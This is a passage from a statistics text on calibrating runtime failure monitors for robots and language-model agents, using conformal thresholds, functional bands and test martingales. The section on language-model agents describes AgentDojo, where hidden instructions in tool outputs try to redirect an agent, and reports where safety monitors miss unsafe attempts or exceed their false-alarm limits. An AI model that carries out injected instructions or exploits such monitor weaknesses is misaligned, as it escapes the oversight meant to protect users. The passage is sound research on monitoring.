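The adaptive rules of the previous section control how many steps cause an alarm over a long period. The robot's owner probably cares more about how often a false alarm interrupts an evening. A low rate per step doesn't settle that, because the robot looks at the dishwasher many times in one run. If each of $n$ steps has a false-alarm probability of $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 5%, this gives:

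| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

The steps of a real run are not independent, and Gao points out that a false-alarm rate of $p$ per step then only limits the rate per run to between $p$ and $np$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The rate per run is lowest when each run has alarms at every step or at none, and highest when no run has more than one alarm. For ten steps at 5%, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and measuring the rate per step more precisely would not narrow this range.

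### One score for each run

The main repair is to treat a whole run as a single observation.

1. Record $K$ ordinary runs without a monitor, and score every step with a frozen detector.
2. Keep only the largest score of each run, which gives $M_1, \ldots, M_K$.
3. Let $l$ be the integer part of $(K+1)\alpha$, and set the threshold $q$ at the $l$-th largest of these maxima.
4. In a new run, raise an alarm as soon as any score exceeds $q$.

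With 99 recorded evenings and a level of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-largest maximum.

The proof is the ranking argument for a single p-value, applied to runs. Scoring every step and taking the maximum is one fixed calculation on a whole run. If the $K+1$ runs are exchangeable, their maxima are too. The new run causes an alarm at some step exactly when its maximum $M_{K+1}$ exceeds $q$, and $M_{K+1}$ is then among the $l$ highest of the $K+1$ maxima. Therefore

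$$P(S_t > q \ \text{for some step } t) = P(M_{K+1} > q) \le \frac{l}{K+1} \le \alpha.$$

The proof requires no assumptions about how the steps of a run relate to each other. They can be almost identical, drift as the rack fills up, or depend on what the robot did earlier. The score at each step may also use anything from the run so far, such as the average of the last ten scores.

The chance of a first false alarm is at most $\alpha$, because a monitored run is the same as an unmonitored one until the first alarm. A false alarm changes the rest of the run, for example when a person reaches into the dishwasher to check, so the bound doesn't cover further alarms.

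Calibrating on whole trajectories raises the threshold. The cat's p-value was 0.04 with one image per evening, but many more evenings will contain a score as high as the cat's when each has hundreds of images. If 30 of the 99 do, the p-value is 31/100, and the robot keeps loading.

Suppose ordinary scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 1.64 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, but keeping that chance at 5% over a whole run of 100 steps requires a threshold of 3.28. If an outlier raises a single score by three standard deviations, the lower threshold catches it 91% of the time and the higher one only 39%. If it raises ten scores by that much, at least one will almost certainly exceed the higher threshold, so raising the threshold reduces detection most for brief outliers.

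Smoothing helps detect weak but persistent outliers. If an outlier raises ten consecutive scores by one standard deviation, the chance that any of them exceeds 3.28 is about 11%. A detector that averages the latest ten scores, with its threshold recalibrated for these averages, catches the same outlier at least 45% of the time, though it may not do so until the outlier fills the ten-step window.

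Ward and colleagues monitor their cable-handling robots using the uncertainty of a model that predicts the robot's next camera and joint readings. They smooth this score over the latest 50 readings and keep each run's maximum. They had only 14 normal runs for this stage, so they split them at random 32 times, each time using seven to set the threshold and seven to test it. At a level of 15%, the monitor caught 95.1% of the failures, mostly dropped cables, and raised false alarms in 12.1% of the normal runs. The false-alarm rate varied by 17 percentage points from split to split.

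If the threshold is the highest of seven maxima, ranking alone predicts an average false-alarm rate of 12.5% and a variation of 16 points, so these results are consistent with the theory. The result for the random comparison scores is harder to explain, because they gave false alarms in about 45% of normal runs, and any score should keep to the limit after a random split. The calculation for that baseline probably differed from the procedure above.

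### Bonferroni splits and time-varying bands

The engineers could instead divide the 5% among the steps. With 100 steps, they would test each step at a level of 0.05% against the same step of the calibration runs. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the chances at each step (the Bonferroni bound), so it is at most 5% however the steps depend on one another.

The split needs at least 1,999 calibration runs, because with fewer, no p-value can be as small as 0.05%. The maximum method needs 19. The split also allows for the worst possible dependence between steps, even when the actual dependence is milder. If the steps are independent, the actual false-alarm rate per run is 4.9%, so little is lost. If all the scores in a run rise and fall together, the rate is 0.05%, a hundredth of what the engineers were willing to accept, and the monitor misses failures it could have caught.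 The maximum method uses maxima from real runs, which already reflect the dependence between steps.

A Bonferroni split does give each step its own threshold, which is useful if ordinary scores change during a run. Functional conformal prediction, which treats a run's scores as a single curve, provides this at a much lower cost. Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed the version that several robot monitors use:

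1. Split the calibration runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to compute the average score $\mu(t)$ at each step, and a scale $s(t)$ for how much scores usually vary there.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest excess over the average, $R_k = \max_t\, (S_{k,t} - \mu(t))/s(t)$.
4. Take the conformal quantile $c$ of these values, as before, and raise an alarm at step $t$ if the score exceeds $\mu(t) + c\,s(t)$.

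The earlier proof applies unchanged, because $R_k$ is again one number per run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) proves the bound for a slightly more cautious version, which measures deviations in both directions but uses only the upper edge of the band.

Suppose the average score rises from 2 to 6 as the rack fills, and 5% of ordinary runs exceed the average by more than 1.5 at some point. With a constant scale, the band's threshold rises from 3.5 to 7.5. A constant threshold would have to lie above 6, or about half of ordinary runs would cause an alarm at the last step. If a cat on the rack at the first step scores 5, it triggers an alarm immediately with the band but not with the constant threshold.

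The band works less well if the timing of events varies between runs. If the robot sometimes needs a second attempt to pick up a glass, everything after that happens later than usual, and the band has to be wider to allow for it. If runs differ in length, there are also few scores for estimating the last part of the band. Splitting the calibration runs also raises the lowest possible level. With 20 calibration runs, a constant threshold can have a level of 5%, but an even split leaves ten runs in the second group, so the level can't be lower than 1/11, or 9.1%.

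### Which runs belong in the reference set

So far, "ordinary" has meant a run in familiar conditions. Robot researchers usually calibrate on successful runs instead, which changes the null hypothesis. The guarantee then limits how often successful runs trigger alarms, and a failed run counts as an outlier even in a familiar kitchen.

Whether a monitor is calibrated on all runs or only on successful ones can greatly affect its power. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the robot succeeded in only 40% of runs under familiar conditions. A monitor calibrated on all familiar runs at a level of 10% can raise an alarm in at most a tenth of them on average. Since 60% of these runs fail, it could catch at most one failure in six, a limit that doesn't apply to a monitor calibrated only on the successes.

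Neither choice limits alarms on runs that succeed in unfamiliar conditions. A robot may succeed with a tablecloth it has never seen, but no calibration run shows what its scores will be on such a run.

The successful runs used for calibration also need to be chosen carefully. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* removed simulated runs in which the robot completed its task in an unacceptable way, for example with jerky movements. If those runs had been left in, the monitor would have treated such behaviour as normal. With them removed, the guarantee covers only acceptable successes. Calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the robot saved the work of recording new runs, but it led to many more false alarms because the robot's own successful runs differ from the demonstrations.

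### STAC: detecting a robot that changes its plans

The same dissertation presents STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), a monitor for robots that plan several actions at a time. A typical robot of this kind predicts its next 16 actions, carries out the first eight, and then predicts 16 more, so consecutive predictions overlap by eight actions. Because these robots generate actions partly at random, two single predictions may differ for harmless reasons, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. STAC therefore samples many predictions each time and measures the distance between consecutive sets.

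A robot that keeps changing its plans produces large distances. STAC adds them up during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Distances are never negative, so the total never falls and is largest at the end of the run. Calibrating on the final totals of successful runs is therefore an instance of the maximum method.

The main simulated test used two robots closing the three lids of a box, with 50 successful runs for calibration and a false-alarm level of 5%. Some test runs had boxes of unfamiliar sizes, which lowered the robots' success rate from 91% to 41%. Over all test runs, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes. On successes with unfamiliar boxes, the false-alarm rate was 7%, even though the guarantee doesn't cover them. Three detectors that compared camera data with the calibration runs flagged all of these successes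 because the boxes looked unusual.

STAC is much worse at detecting a robot that sticks to a bad plan. In a task where robots had to cover an object with a cloth, they often dropped the cloth too early without hesitating, and STAC caught 12% of the failures. Adding a vision-language model that watched the video and judged the robots' progress raised this to 88%, with false alarms in 11% of the successes. The combination has no proven limit on its false-alarm rate. It raises an alarm when either monitor does, so its rate can be as high as the sum of the two monitors' rates, and nobody had calibrated the vision-language model.

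On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The results are encouraging, but they don't test the 5% guarantee, because only ten successful runs were available for calibration. By the dissertation's formula, ten runs cannot support a false-alarm guarantee below 9.1%.

### FIPER: requiring two warning signs

FIPER, a monitor built by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the robot is also uncertain about what to do. It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar image alone is a poor sign of failure.

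Two neural networks measure how unusual an observation is. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs, and its error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations. This error is the score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of possible action sequences and computes their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because it is also high when a robot could equally well pick up either of two cups, which is not a problem as long as every sample clearly aims at one cup. FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and compares the sum with that score's threshold.

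Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds keeps the guarantee, because FIPER can then raise an alarm only in a run where the action score exceeds its threshold, and at level $\alpha$ that happens in at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs. This holds even if the two scores are dependent. If either score were enough to raise an alarm, the limit would be $2\alpha$. The joint rule is somewhat conservative, because the two scores may rarely be high together in a successful run. The engineers could bring the false-alarm rate closer to $\alpha$ by rescaling the two scores, taking the smaller one at each step, and calibrating a single threshold on its maximum over each run.

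The tests covered three simulated tasks, with 50 calibration runs each, and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, with ten each. Many of the test runs had changed objects or starting positions. These are averages over the five tasks and over levels from 1% to 10%. The last column gives the average time of the alarm in failures that the monitor caught, as a share of the longest run allowed:

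| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signs | Functional band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either sign | Functional band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

With both signs required, the band caught more failures than the constant threshold but raised slightly more false alarms. It wasn't faster on average, but some of the failures that only the band caught may have become visible late in the run.

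Of the three joint rules, the threshold set separately for each step gave the earliest alarms. It is based on the average and spread of the calibration scores at that step and isn't adjusted for the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate for a whole run. FIPER's main results use this threshold, including the 78% average of the share of failures and the share of successes it classified correctly. Römer and colleagues argue that the conformal thresholds react so late that they are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

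The constant threshold and the band also exceeded their intended levels, which averaged 5.5%. Likely reasons are that the guarantee doesn't cover successes with changed objects, the same runs served for both training and calibration, and ten runs are too few for nearly all of the levels tested.

### Alarms for language-model agents

Gao applied the same idea to agents built on language models, with repeated attempts in place of steps. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as a messaging service and an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. The monitor reads the model's internal activations just after the agent receives the hidden instructions, and predicts whether the agent will carry them out.

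The agent made ten attempts at each case. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, so Gao calibrated on the highest score among each case's safe attempts. Gao used 100 calibration cases and set the thresholds strictly enough for the false-alarm guarantee to hold with 95% confidence.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common summary of a monitor's quality. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One of Gao's monitors, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. But at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% setting it caught four.

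These results can occur together because the AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while the threshold depends only on the highest safe scores. Suppose 8% of safe attempts score higher than every unsafe one, and the other 92% score lower. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that at most 5% of safe attempts exceed misses every unsafe attempt. Taking the largest of up to ten safe scores per case raises the threshold further.

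Three other monitors, which used the activations at the end of the request, the visible text, or both, caught more than half of the unsafe cases at the 10% setting. But they raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of the cases with safe attempts, about twice the intended limit. Gao's calculation in the section on calibration sets showed that an unlucky calibration set is a poor explanation for this excess.

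Gao also recalibrated the text-based monitor for different numbers of attempts per case. At the 5% setting, the monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. We would expect this decline from repeated looks, but Gao did the analysis after the main results, the one-attempt figure is based on 14 unsafe cases, and the 10% setting showed no steady decline.

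On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, an agent used a web browser to operate customer-management software. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 calibration units, too few to certify a threshold even at 10%. As a result, the monitor raised no false alarms, which Gao rightly doesn't count as a success.

This is limited evidence against such monitors. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases on AgentDojo before running the test, but there were only 38, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. Both benchmarks used one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered one kind of attack. In two other settings, where the monitor checked each request only once, monitors that combined activations with other information had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. At the 5% setting, they caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect and kept false alarms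 below 3%.

### When new runs differ from the old ones

Calibrating on whole runs removes the need for exchangeable steps, but the new run must still be exchangeable with the calibration runs. This condition fails most obviously when the agent gets a new task. In the AgentDojo test, the agent and the thresholds stayed fixed, but the calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, which may partly explain the doubled false-alarm rates. The rates also varied between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

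Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared failure detectors on robots that follow written instructions, using functional bands calibrated on successful runs. With one robot model, they report these averages of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Novelty detector | Tasks seen before | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
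| Distance to the nearest successful examples | 76% | 64% |
| Distance from the average success, scaled by its spread | 67% | 51% |
| Likelihood under a learned model of successes | 66% | 55% |

A drop in this average could come from more false alarms, more missed failures or both, so it doesn't measure the broken guarantee separately. The drop does show that a novelty score can work on old tasks but be nearly useless on new ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that unfamiliar observations alone don't reliably indicate failure for robots trained on a wide range of tasks.

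A new task can also raise the false-alarm rate by taking longer. If steps are independent, a threshold calibrated to give a false alarm on 5% of 100-step runs will give one on 9.75% of 200-step runs, even if the distribution of scores at each step is unchanged.

Updating the robot's software also breaks the assumption, because a new policy moves the robot differently and leads it into different situations. For STAC and FIPER, the update also changes the scores directly, since they depend on the actions the policy proposes. The old calibration runs no longer represent the robot's behavior, so the engineers have to record new ones. A change in the people using the robot can have the same effect, even if the software stays the same. If a company calibrates its robots in the homes of volunteers who rinse their plates and then sells them to families who don't, the robots will handle dirtier dishes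 from the start than they did during calibration.

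## Accumulating evidence during a run

A threshold on a run's highest score does not use the other scores, so twenty slightly unusual images count for no more than one. Suppose a greasy film forms on the robot's lens. The engineers test one image each evening at a level of 5%, and the p-value is 0.10 on seven evenings in a row. No alarm goes off, although seven independent p-values of 0.10 or less would have a probability of only one in ten million if the images were ordinary.

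### Betting on small p-values

The engineers can combine such weak signs by treating each p-value as the outcome of a bet. They start with evidence of 1 and multiply it after each image by a factor $f(p)$, which is never negative and averages one when the p-value is uniform. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) lists the power bet as a standard choice:

$$f(p) = \varepsilon\, p^{\varepsilon - 1}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

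For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$.

| P-value | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 5 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, so two in a row give 5 × 5 = 25, which is above the alarm threshold of 20 for a 5% level. With the film on the lens, the evidence reaches 24.7 on the seventh evening.

The product $M_n = f(p_1) f(p_2) \cdots f(p_n)$ is a conformal test martingale. If the p-values are independent and uniform, each new factor averages one whatever came before, so the evidence has no upward drift. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then limits the chance that it ever gets high:

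$$P\left(M_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, imagine that the engineers stop each stream of images as soon as its evidence reaches 20. Evidence from ordinary streams behaves like money in a fair game, so stopping early can't raise its average above one. But if more than 5% of ordinary streams reached 20, those streams alone would raise the average above one.

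The engineers may therefore check the evidence after every image, for as long as they like. Repeating an ordinary test does not give the same protection against false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied companies that use one language model to grade another's output and want to know whether the grader has changed. The common practice of repeating a 5% test on the latest grades after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

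The best $\varepsilon$ depends on how strong the signs are. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 6.3, but a p-value of 0.10 multiplies it by 0.79, so the film on the lens, with p-values near 0.10, would count as evidence that nothing was wrong. Engineers who don't know what to expect can run several bets in parallel and average their evidence. The average of fair bets is still fair, and with 19 bets it is always at least 1/19 of the evidence from the best bet.

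### Growing and fixed calibration sets

Multiplying the factors requires the p-values to be independent, or at least each bet to be fair given the earlier p-values. One way to get independence is to rank each new score among all the scores so far, then add it to the calibration set. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, every order of $n$ scores is equally likely. The second score can take 2 ranks among the first two, the third can take 3 among the first three, and so on, so there is one possible list of ranks for each order. All the lists are therefore equally likely, which makes the ranks independent. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothed p-values, which are exactly uniform as well as independent. Ordinary p-values are slightly larger, so with the power bet they can only lower the evidence.

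The drawback is that unusual images also join the calibration set. If all the images taken through the film score about the same, each new one ranks near the middle of the earlier ones. The p-value of a new image rises from 0.10 to about 0.25 after 60 evenings, and the evidence stops growing. Vovk and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on white wines and tested it on red ones. With one novelty score, the evidence levelled off after roughly 900 red wines. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that the evidence may never grow if the change is present from the first observation, because the stream is then exchangeable.

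A fixed calibration set avoids this contamination, but then all the p-values depend on the same set, which may be unrepresentative. For one in 20 calibration sets of 99 images, more than 9% of ordinary images get p-values of 0.05 or less. Suppose the rate is exactly 9%, and a bettor multiplies the evidence by 1.8 after each such p-value and by 0.958 after any other. This bet would be fair if the rate were 5%, but at 9% the evidence typically passes 20 after about 220 ordinary images. A bettor who adapts to past p-values can find such a bet without knowing that the calibration set caused the high rate.

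Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, give an exact correction. With $n$ calibration scores, the probability that new inlier number $t$ lands in a given position among them is

$$\frac{1 + N}{n + t},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier new scores that landed there. This is the Pólya urn from the section on testing many points. The bettor chooses a probability for each position before seeing the image, and multiplies the evidence by the chosen probability divided by the true one.

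Suppose the bettor always gives a 5% probability to the top position, above all 99 calibration scores. The first image to land there multiplies the evidence by 0.05/(1/100) = 5, the second by 0.05/(2/101) = 2.5, and the third by 0.05/(3/102) = 1.7. After three such images the corrected evidence is 21.5, whereas multiplying by 5 each time, without the correction, would give 125.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, instead subtract a penalty from each bet to account for error in the calibration set. Their guarantee holds with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set used, whereas Kuang and Xia's holds on average over calibration sets. In Kuang and Xia's comparison on simulated data, the exact correction reached 80% detection sooner than the penalised method in every setting taken from Shaer and colleagues.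 *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) adds that the penalised method reacts slowly to late changes because its betting rule targets the best constant bet over the whole stream.

Some monitors use a fixed calibration set without correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) ranks new scores against 500 harmless ones and acknowledges that Ville's inequality has not been proved to hold in this case. One of its false-alarm checks drew the test streams from the same 500 scores, so it could not have revealed an unlucky calibration set.

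### What dependence does to the evidence

Neither kind of calibration set helps if the scores depend on each other over time. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the effect of this dependence for models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series. Each score measures the error of a whole forecast, and each forecast starts one step after the previous one. Consecutive forecasts therefore share 95 of their 96 target values, and their scores are almost the same.

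To isolate this effect, they simulated 60 streams of 20,000 steps in which nothing changed and the scoring formula was exactly right. They used a growing calibration set and averaged 19 power bets. When every forecast had fresh target values, the evidence crossed the 5% line in 2 or 3 of the 60 streams, depending on the random numbers used in the p-values. Ville's inequality allows at most 3 on average. When the targets overlapped, it did so in 58 or 59 streams, because an unlucky stretch of data enters 96 consecutive scores and so adds to the evidence 96 times.

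Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. These scores crossed the threshold in 0.9% of cases, compared with 73.5% for matched blocks without the spacing, so the improvement isn't due to having fewer observations. Spacing makes the scores independent and Ville's inequality holds again, but only because the scoring formula was correct and fixed. Spacing also reduced crossings to 0.3% for a forecasting system that kept learning, but the guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

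On real records of weather, traffic, electricity use and transformer temperatures, the evidence crossed the threshold in all 180 runs. Spacing reduced the share from 63% to 3% under one feedback schedule and from 67% to 4% under another. Han and colleagues don't treat this as restoring the guarantee, because real data have dependence of their own. Even with errors from forecasting models that had stopped learning, the evidence crossed the threshold in all 45 runs.

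Spacing out the scores helps little within one robot run, because keeping every 96th score would leave only one or two from a run of 100 steps.

A monitor can use an explicit model of the environment instead of exchangeable data. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of cells, whose moves should succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. A monitor could multiply the evidence by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. Under the model, the expected factor is at most 0.995 regardless of what happened in earlier steps, so Ville's inequality holds even if the steps depend on each other. If wind raised the success rate to 95%, the evidence would typically reach 20 after about 67 moves. Engineers rarely have such a model for a setting like a kitchen, but they may have recordings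 of many runs.

### Comparing failing runs with successful ones

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use such recordings to monitor agents built on language models. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step, and the evidence after step $t$ is a ratio of probability densities:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}.$$

The evidence for failure is the ratio $p_{\text{fail}}/p_{\text{success}}$, so a sequence of scores that is four times as common in failing runs as in successful ones gives evidence of 4. In successful runs, this ratio is a test martingale, however strongly the steps depend on each other, because the densities describe whole sequences. Its average is one because multiplying it by $p_{\text{success}}$ gives $p_{\text{fail}}$, which sums to one. Among all e-processes (evidence that averages at most one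 in successful runs, whenever the user chooses to stop), it also has the highest average logarithm in failing runs.

The densities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step to estimate the chance that the run will fail. The ratio equals the estimated odds of failure multiplied by the overall odds of success. For an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs, an estimated 50% chance of failure gives evidence of 1 × 4 = 4, and the evidence reaches 20 when the estimate reaches 83%.

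A threshold of $1/\alpha$ is no longer guaranteed to work when the densities are estimated. E-valuator therefore takes the largest value of $M_t$ from each run in a separate set of successful runs and sets its threshold from those maxima. This makes it a maximum-score threshold, with $M_t$ as a better score. The threshold must also hold with high confidence, which requires at least 116 successful runs with the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues recommend for a 5% level.

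Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, replace the $1/\alpha$ threshold in the same way for e-processes in general. They mainly want to detect more, because $1/\alpha$ is often higher than necessary. But their proof uses only the exchangeability of whole runs, so the new threshold would also be valid when dependence between steps inflates the evidence. To use it, the engineers must fix the length of monitoring in advance and record independent ordinary runs of that length.

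Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%:

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| Verifier's stated probability, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
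| Estimated ratio with a variant of the $1/\alpha$ line | 41% | 84% |

The comparison may make E-valuator look better than it is. The calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate of only 12%, when 40% was allowed, possibly because the verifier gave its probabilities as text and many runs had the same score. A 40% limit is also far higher than most overseers would accept. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 16%, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%.

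### Learning the warning signs

E-valuator takes its verifier as given. *Learn then Bet* learns simple warning signs from recorded runs, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool returned an error". A search combines them into a rule that should hold at few steps of successful runs and at many steps of failing ones. With $X_t = 1$ if the rule holds at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the evidence is multiplied at each step by

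$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}},$$

where $p_0$ is a reference rate for the rule and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet.

The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, and a coding agent based on an 8-billion-parameter model. The search learned from 180 runs and chose seven combinations of ten warning signs. The reference rate was 78%, so the evidence rose by 6.5% at each step where the rule held and fell by 23% where it didn't. To reach the alarm line of 100, the rule had to hold for 73 steps in a row, or for more steps if there were gaps.

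On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. It saved 34.46% of the tokens. Among the runs it did not stop, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without a monitor.

With an alarm line of 100, even an ideal version of the method would guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most 11%. The alarm line contributes 1%, and the other 10% is an allowance for successful runs in which the rule holds more often than the reference rate. Learning the rule from the same runs adds further terms to the bound. If the true rate were 11%, three or more false alarms in 22 successful runs would occur 44% of the time, so the result is compatible with the theory, but 22 runs are too few to test it closely. The guarantee also holds only if future successes are exchangeable with past successes, and future failures with past failures.

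### A single threshold as the alternative

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares E-valuator with one calibrated threshold on the verifier's score at each step, to test whether accumulating evidence is worthwhile. The tests used mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful requests.

The single threshold was competitive with E-valuator. E-valuator caught the most failures in the conversations, while the threshold caught the most on the single requests. On the mathematics problems, E-valuator caught about as many failures as the threshold with the same kind of high-confidence guarantee. The version of E-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ line exceeded its false-alarm limit at 5% and 10% with one of the two problem-solving models, which is expected when the densities are only estimates.

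The threshold also raised its alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution, while E-valuator took much longer. These averages cover only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches late or subtle errors will look slower. Even so, the result differs from that of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found E-valuator faster than a calibrated threshold on the same kind of problem, with different agents and verifiers.

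The quality of the verifier mattered more than the alarm rule. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of one model's wrong solutions when they used a trained verifier, but about 50% when they used the model's own confidence in its words. A single threshold is therefore the sensible default for an agent's runs, and accumulation is worth testing when failures produce many weak signs instead of one strong one.

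### Streams without an end

A robot that works for years has a different problem, because its evidence shrinks on ordinary evenings. The power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ then typically loses 18% of its evidence per image. The average across streams stays at one only because the evidence grows very large by chance in a few of them. After 100 ordinary evenings, the evidence is typically about four billionths, and images taken through the film on the lens have to make up that loss before they can cause an alarm.

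One remedy is to restart the evidence. The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum") keeps the largest value that the evidence could have reached from any past starting point:

$$C_n = \max(C_{n-1}, 1)\, f(p_n).$$

After an ordinary evening, there is then at most one bet's loss to make up. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence from all starting points instead of taking the largest. Vovk and colleagues show that, for both procedures, the average time to the first false alarm is at least $c$ observations when the alarm line is at $c$.

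An average run length is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and no detector can have both a finite average run length and a limit below 100%. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain that if the average is finite, every ordinary stream eventually causes a false alarm, because streams that never caused one would make the average infinite. The average also allows many early alarms if the other streams last long enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore prove an extra limit for their own restarted detectors. With an average of at least 10,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 is at most 1%.

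They also show how to restart while keeping the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A new bet begins at every step $k$ with a stake $w_k$, and the stakes add up to at most one, so the total is still a fair game. If the stakes shrink slowly, a bet that starts just after a late change is only moderately held back by its small stake. The table gives the approximate number of evenings until an alarm if every p-value after the film appears is 0.10. The weighted version uses stakes proportional to $k^{-1.1}$ and takes the largest weighted value.

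| Detector | Guarantee | Film from the start | After 100 ordinary evenings | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One martingale | At most 5% of ordinary streams ever cause an alarm | 7 | 49 | 429 |
| Weighted restarts | Same | 12 | 23 | 29 |
| CUSUM with a line at 1,000 | First false alarm after at least 1,000 evenings on average | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In a simulation with a bolder bet, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found that weighted restarts detected the change up to about 350 times faster than a single martingale. Restarts made almost no difference in the wine data, where the change came after 1,000 white wines. One of Vovk and colleagues' detectors needed a median of 70 red wines to detect it without restarts and 68 with CUSUM. The gain was probably this small because they used a cautious bet, which loses little before a change.

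All of these detectors are designed to detect any lasting departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones such as a season of dinner parties. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the martingale with weighted p-values, so the monitor adapts to mild changes in the inputs but still detects harmful changes.

### False discoveries in a stream

The company may instead want to judge each image separately as it arrives from the kitchens, with a technician checking every flag. It can then limit the false discovery rate at every point in the stream, using an online counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In LORD++, which *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes as that counterpart, image $t$ is flagged if its p-value is at most

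$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha \sum_{j \ge 2} \gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the time of the $j$-th flag, only flags before time $t$ count, $w_0$ is a starting allowance below $\alpha$, and the numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ are nonnegative and add up to one. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each flag adds to it. The levels used so far never add up to more than $\alpha$ times the number of flags (or $\alpha$ if there are none), which keeps the estimated share of false flags at or below $\alpha$.

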